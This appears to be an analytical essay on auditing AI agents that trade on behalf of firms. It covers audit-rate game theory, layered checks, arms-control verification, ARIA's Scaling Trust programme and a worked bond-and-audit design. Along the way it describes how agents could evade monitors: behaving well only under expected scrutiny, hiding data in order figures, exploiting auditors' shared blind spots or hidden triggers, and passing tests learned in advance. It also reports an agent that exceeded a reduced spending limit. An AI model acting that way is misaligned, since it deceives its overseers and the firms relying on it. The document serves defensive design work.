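Many audits cover only part of a system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices a fault in an inspected control 80 per cent of the time. The chance of catching a particular fault is 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, in one year and 69 per cent over three, assuming each year's inspection is independent of the others. If the auditor misses 20 per cent of faults because the method can never detect them, the three-year figure falls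 to 63 per cent, and further audits using the same method cannot raise it above 80 per cent.

### When the auditor can't commit

An audit rate of 0.2 deters cheating only if the auditor sticks to it. Once nobody cheats, audits cost money and find nothing, so an auditor who is free to choose will stop auditing, which gives owners a reason to cheat again.

Suppose an audit costs 5, has a 0.5 chance of catching a cheat, and earns the auditor 100 when it does. If a fraction *x* of owners cheat, an audit brings in *x* × 0.5 × 100 = 50*x* on average, which covers its cost only if *x* is at least 0.1. With less cheating the auditor would stop checking, and with more it would check every deal. In equilibrium, owners therefore cheat 10 per cent of the time, and the auditor checks 20 per cent of deals.

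Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's payoffs. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) derives this for perfect detection, where the cheating rate equals the cost of an audit divided by the value of a catch. The penalty isn't in that formula, so raising it from 1,000 to 10,000 in the example cuts the audit rate from 20 to 2 per cent but leaves cheating at 10 per cent. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds the same "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI system that solves problems and another that audits it. In laboratory experiments, inspectors do inspect less when penalties are higher, but offenders respond to penalties more than the theory predicts, so larger penalties probably reduce cheating somewhat.

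Cheaper audits reduce cheating more reliably. If automation cuts the cost from 5 to 0.5, cheating settles at 1 per cent.

Committing to an audit rate in advance is better still. If each cheat costs the auditor's client 100, the client loses 10 per deal on average when the auditor can't commit. A binding audit rate just above 0.2 costs about 1 per deal and removes the reason to cheat. Software makes such a commitment fairly easy, because the two owners can pay for the audits beforehand and let a program choose which deals to audit, using a random number that neither owner controls.

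The auditor should randomly select which messages to check after the agents have committed to them. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) recommends this order for checking a sample of an AI system's outputs. The auditor can also investigate when something looks wrong, but *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) advises keeping some audits random, because agents may otherwise learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny.

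These calculations are simple because the theory of realistic cases is incomplete. Nearly every check on an AI agent is noisy or partial. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives optimal audit policies for several settings but leaves this kind of verification as an open problem.

### When layers add up

Suppose that reviewing an agent's logs catches 60 per cent of cheats and rerunning its sessions catches 50 per cent. If their misses are independent, both checks miss 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 per cent of cheats, so together they catch 80 per cent. If the rerun catches nothing that the log review misses, the pair catches only 60 per cent and the rerun is a waste of money. The rerun could also catch everything that the log review misses, in which case the pair catches every cheat.

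Two checks tend to miss the same cheating when they depend on the same thing. A log review and a rerun both fail if the owner has falsified the log. Two hardware reports both fail if someone has stolen the manufacturer's signing key. A hardware report and a count of the goods delivered have much less in common, so a cheater would have to defeat each in a different way.

Combining checks also increases false alarms. If each of the two checks wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest agents, and these errors are independent, 9.75 per cent of honest agents will be flagged by at least one check. False alarms weaken deterrence, because an owner who may be penalised even when honest has less to gain from honesty. If *d* is the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, cheating raises the expected penalty by only *a* × 1,000 × (*d* − *f*).

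The table compares four rules for deciding when an owner pays the penalty of 1,000, with the gain from cheating still at 100. Under the last rule, a flag leads to a full investigation, which is assumed to clear 90 per cent of flagged honest agents and confirm 95 per cent of flagged cheats.

| An owner pays if | Cheats caught | Honest agents penalised | Lowest audit rate that deters | Average cost to an honest owner per deal |
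|---|---|---|---|---|
| The log review flags it | 60% | 5% | 18% | 9 |
| Either check flags it | 80% | 9.75% | 14% | 14 |
| Both checks flag it | 30% | 0.25% | 34% | 0.8 |
| Either flags it and an investigation confirms | 76% | 1% | 13% | 1.3 |

Penalising an owner whenever either check raises a flag catches more cheats, but honest owners pay 50% more than under the log review alone. Requiring both flags protects honest owners but needs more than twice as many audits. The investigation gives most of the benefit of both rules but adds a step for deals that raise a flag. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms* recommends a similar escalation, with closer scrutiny after a weak signal, restrictions on what the agent may communicate after a stronger one, and sanctions only when confidence is high.

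### Lessons from arms control

States have faced the same problem for decades, since each wants proof that its rivals are complying with an agreement but doesn't want to expose its own secrets. Harack and colleagues, who study how states could verify agreements about AI, conclude that every verification tool is imperfect and that agreements will often need several at once.

They distinguish two ways of combining tools. In compound verification, one tool covers another's weakness. For example, inspectors could watch chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can tamper with the hardware that signs reports. In parallel verification, a cheat has to defeat several independent tools. As with the log review and the rerun, the benefit depends on the tools being independent, which is hard to establish against an adversary looking for a shared weakness.

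Harack and colleagues think that a few years of serious work could make rules about computation in data centres verifiable. They are much less hopeful about AI-enabled weapons, because any inspection detailed enough to be useful would reveal military secrets.

Treaties can also make cheating easier to spot. The START treaty on nuclear weapons required both sides to broadcast the data from missile tests unencrypted. Under other agreements, each state declares its relevant sites or equipment. An undeclared site is then a violation in itself, so inspectors who find one don't have to work out what it is for. Two firms could likewise declare every system that will handle a deal.

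The Open Skies Treaty of 1992 allowed its members to fly unarmed reconnaissance aircraft over one another's territory. Harack and colleagues cite it as an agreement that helped each state gather more complete intelligence. Each member accepted surveillance in return for the right to observe the others, which suggests that agents may also accept an intrusive check more readily if it applies to both sides. Inspection rules cannot prevent a member from leaving such an arrangement, as the United States did in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

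Some of these lessons don't apply well to software. A state can use satellites and spies to look for a rival's undeclared sites, but a firm has no comparable view of another firm's servers. An owner can also copy or delete an agent in seconds, while a missile base is hard to move. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent, so the penalty has to fall on its owner.

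In other respects, agents are easier to check than states. Firms can post bonds and sue each other, while no court can force a major power to pay. A referee can rerun an agent's session, which is impossible with a government's decision. Agents may also make thousands of deals a year, enough for random sampling to work.

### Current programmes

Scaling Trust is the largest programme aimed directly at trust between agents. It is run by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, which puts the programme's budget at £49.8 million. The programme's thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), proposes basic research, a public competition called the Arena, and free tools for negotiating and enforcing agreements. It recommends secure hardware for low-stakes dealings today, and cryptography for high-stakes dealings that need little computation or can tolerate delay.

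The Arena could supply numbers that designers of audit schemes currently have to guess. Each agent will get a task and a security policy, such as a rule against leaking certain data, and organisers will score it on both. Red teams will take part solely to make other agents break their policies. The results would show how often protections fail under deliberate attack, which ordinary benchmarks rarely measure.

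There are no competition results yet. The organisers first planned to open the Arena in the third quarter of 2026, but ARIA's *Scaling Trust* web page now gives early 2027. An initial specification is already out. In November 2026 the Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI) announced a £2.4 million grant from ARIA. Its researchers want a supplier's agent to be able to prove claims about production, emissions and finances without revealing the records. They hypothesise that such proofs will lead to agreements that would otherwise fail.

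In a framework written for the Australian government and published in August 2026, Reid and colleagues consider organisations that already use agents. They distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations accept common rules, or agents meet in the open with no shared authority. In the third situation, they advise treating every counterpart as untrusted, however cooperative it seems. An organisation should decide beforehand which counterparts its agents may deal with, at what stakes, after what checks, and when the agents must withdraw.

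They don't prescribe particular controls or thresholds, because the right choice depends on the use. A firm that follows their advice still has to work out its own thresholds.

### A design for two purchasing agents

Suppose two manufacturers that don't compete with each other buy the same scarce component. Each has a purchasing agent built on a model that the firm wants to keep secret. By pooling their monthly orders, the firms can get a discount that saves each of them $2,000. To plan the order, the agents have to tell each other how much their firms expect to need.

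Each firm promises the other to pay for its own share and to use the other's figures only for the joint order. A firm that broke the second promise could buy up components before the other firm got to them. We assume this would gain it 5,000 dollars and cost the other firm 10,000.

The agents meet in a sealed session on a neutral cloud company's hardware. An escrow program collects both payments and places the order. The firms choose one main check for each of the five claims involved in relying on a counterpart:

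| Claim | Check | Assumed chance of a costly failure |
|---|---|---|
| The disclosure is genuine and complete | Each owner gives an auditor a commitment to its whole agent and a signed list of every system that will see the other firm's figures | 3% |
| The disclosed program is running | A signed hardware report when the session opens | 1% |
| It behaves as claimed | An audit inside a sealed session before the first order | 4% |
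| Its output determines what happens | The escrow program pays and places the order itself | 1% |
| Nobody replaces or overrides it | A fresh hardware report with every message, and deletion of the session's data afterwards | 1% |

The 4 per cent assumes that one owner in twenty would train its agent to cheat despite the penalties, and that the audit catches 22 per cent of such agents, the average for AuditBench's hardest models. The other figures are guesses that each firm should replace with its own estimates. The 10 per cent total is an upper limit on the combined risk, whether or not the failures are related.

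How the session is set up matters as much as which checks are used. If either firm saw the total order, it could subtract its own share and learn the other's needs, so each should see only its own delivery and a fixed discounted price. Requiring orders in multiples of 500 also limits how much of the other firm's data an agent can hide in the digits of its own order.

The escrow program should check each firm's spending limit at the moment of payment. Reid and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that looks up its limit only once, at the start of a long negotiation. Its owner then cuts the limit from $20,000 to $10,000, and the agent closes a deal above the new limit.

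None of this can stop an owner from using a system it didn't declare, so the firms add random audits and a bond. After each order, a random number decides whether there is a full audit, with a one-in-five chance. The auditor reviews the logs, reruns the session inside sealed hardware and looks at what each firm bought during the following weeks. We assume that this catches 60 per cent of cheats, a cautious figure because several of the checks rely on the same logs, and that 1 per cent of honest firms still fail after every flag is investigated.

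Each firm posts a bond of 50,000 dollars. Cheating then raises a firm's expected loss by 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.01) × 50,000 = 5,900 dollars, which is more than the 5,000 it would gain. The victim should receive only enough of a forfeited bond to cover its loss, since a larger reward would encourage false accusations. The audit must finish before the next order, or a firm could cheat twice and lose the bond only once.

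An honest firm pays for this protection on every order:

- 100 dollars for audits, if each costs 500
- 100 dollars for the risk of losing the bond by mistake
- 250 dollars for tying up 50,000 dollars for a month, at 6 per cent a year

With a 10 per cent risk of being cheated, and ignoring any compensation, each firm can expect to gain 0.9 × 2,000 − 0.1 × 10,000 − 450 = 350 dollars per order, so the deal is only just worth making.

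The firms should decline the deal if being cheated would cost more than 13,500 dollars, nearly seven times the saving, because the expected gain falls to zero at that point. This limit is very sensitive to the estimate of the remaining risk. It rises to 29,000 dollars if the risk is 5 per cent and falls to 5,750 dollars if the risk is 20 per cent.

They should also decline the deal, or change its terms, if the gain from cheating exceeds 5,900 dollars, because the bond would no longer deter cheating. Auditing every order would raise that limit to 29,500 dollars. But audits and mistaken penalties would then cost each honest firm 800 dollars more per order, and the deal would be worth making only if the loss from being cheated were less than 5,500 dollars.

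If the saving, the temptation and the possible loss all double, the firms can double the bond and the larger deal is still worthwhile. This stops working when a firm can't afford the bond. It also stops working when the prize is large enough to pay for an attack on the hardware or a bribe to the auditor, because the 10 per cent estimate is then too low. If the agents had to exchange something like a secret product design, whose loss no bond could compensate for, the firms should keep it out of the session.

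The audit rate should rise with the size of the order, however many earlier orders went well. An agent that kept its word on small deals may still defect on a large one, which Reid and colleagues call "last-mile betrayal".

### Who audits the auditor?

The bond gives a firm that cheated a strong reason to bribe the auditor. Once the draw selects its order for audit, the firm has a 60 per cent chance of losing 50,000 dollars, so it would pay up to 30,000 dollars for a clean verdict. A larger bond would increase the amount it would pay.

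Suppose a second auditor re-examines a quarter of all clean verdicts and exposes 60 per cent of the corrupt ones it re-examines. To deter a 30,000-dollar bribe, the first auditor would need a bond of at least 30,000 / (0.25 × 0.6) = 200,000 dollars, four times each firm's bond. An established auditing company could probably afford that, or would probably lose as much in future business if exposed.

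Reviewing clean verdicts also reveals the auditor's honest mistakes, which nobody would otherwise notice. For this reason, *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* includes a hidden random review of outputs that the auditor didn't flag. The firms could also plant sessions with known cheating among the ones they send for audit. The share of planted sessions that the auditor catches is a direct estimate of its detection rate, at least for cheats that resemble the planted ones.

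An auditor can also use tests to learn things the agent's owner wants to keep private. Harack and colleagues give the example of an inspector who finds a weakness in a military AI model by testing whether it recognises a certain camouflage pattern. A purchasing agent's auditor could design questions to find out the highest price the agent would pay. Owners will therefore want to inspect the tests, but an owner who knows the tests can train its agent to pass them. Harack and colleagues suggest making the testing system public while keeping the test questions secret. Several parties could also develop tests independently, compare the results, and investigate any test whose results differ sharply from the others. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fully solve the problem.

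The auditor may be an AI agent too. If it runs on the same model as the agent it audits, it could overlook the same things, respond to the same hidden trigger or accept the same bad argument. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation can't tell whether its counterparts' agents run on the same commercial model as its own unless the shared rules require disclosure. Two firms that keep their models secret could therefore unknowingly use an auditor that runs on the same model as their agents. They can avoid this by telling a neutral party which base model each agent uses, who can then choose an auditor built on a different model.

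Auditors from different developers can still share blind spots, and an audit scheme can measure the overlap by planting cheats and counting how many escape both auditors. Suppose one auditor misses 40 out of 100 planted cheats and another misses 50. If their errors are independent, about 20 cheats should escape both. If 38 do, the second auditor adds almost nothing, because it catches only 2 of the 40 cheats the first one missed.

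In the purchasing design, it would matter little if a shared model weakened the audit before the first order. That audit catches so few cheats that losing it entirely would raise the assumed risk only from 10 to about 11 per cent. Weakening the random audits would matter more. If a shared blind spot cut their detection rate from 60 to 30 per cent, the expected penalty for cheating would fall to 2,900 dollars, below the 5,000 dollars a cheat would gain. The firms would then have to audit at least 35 per cent of orders instead of 20 to deter cheating.
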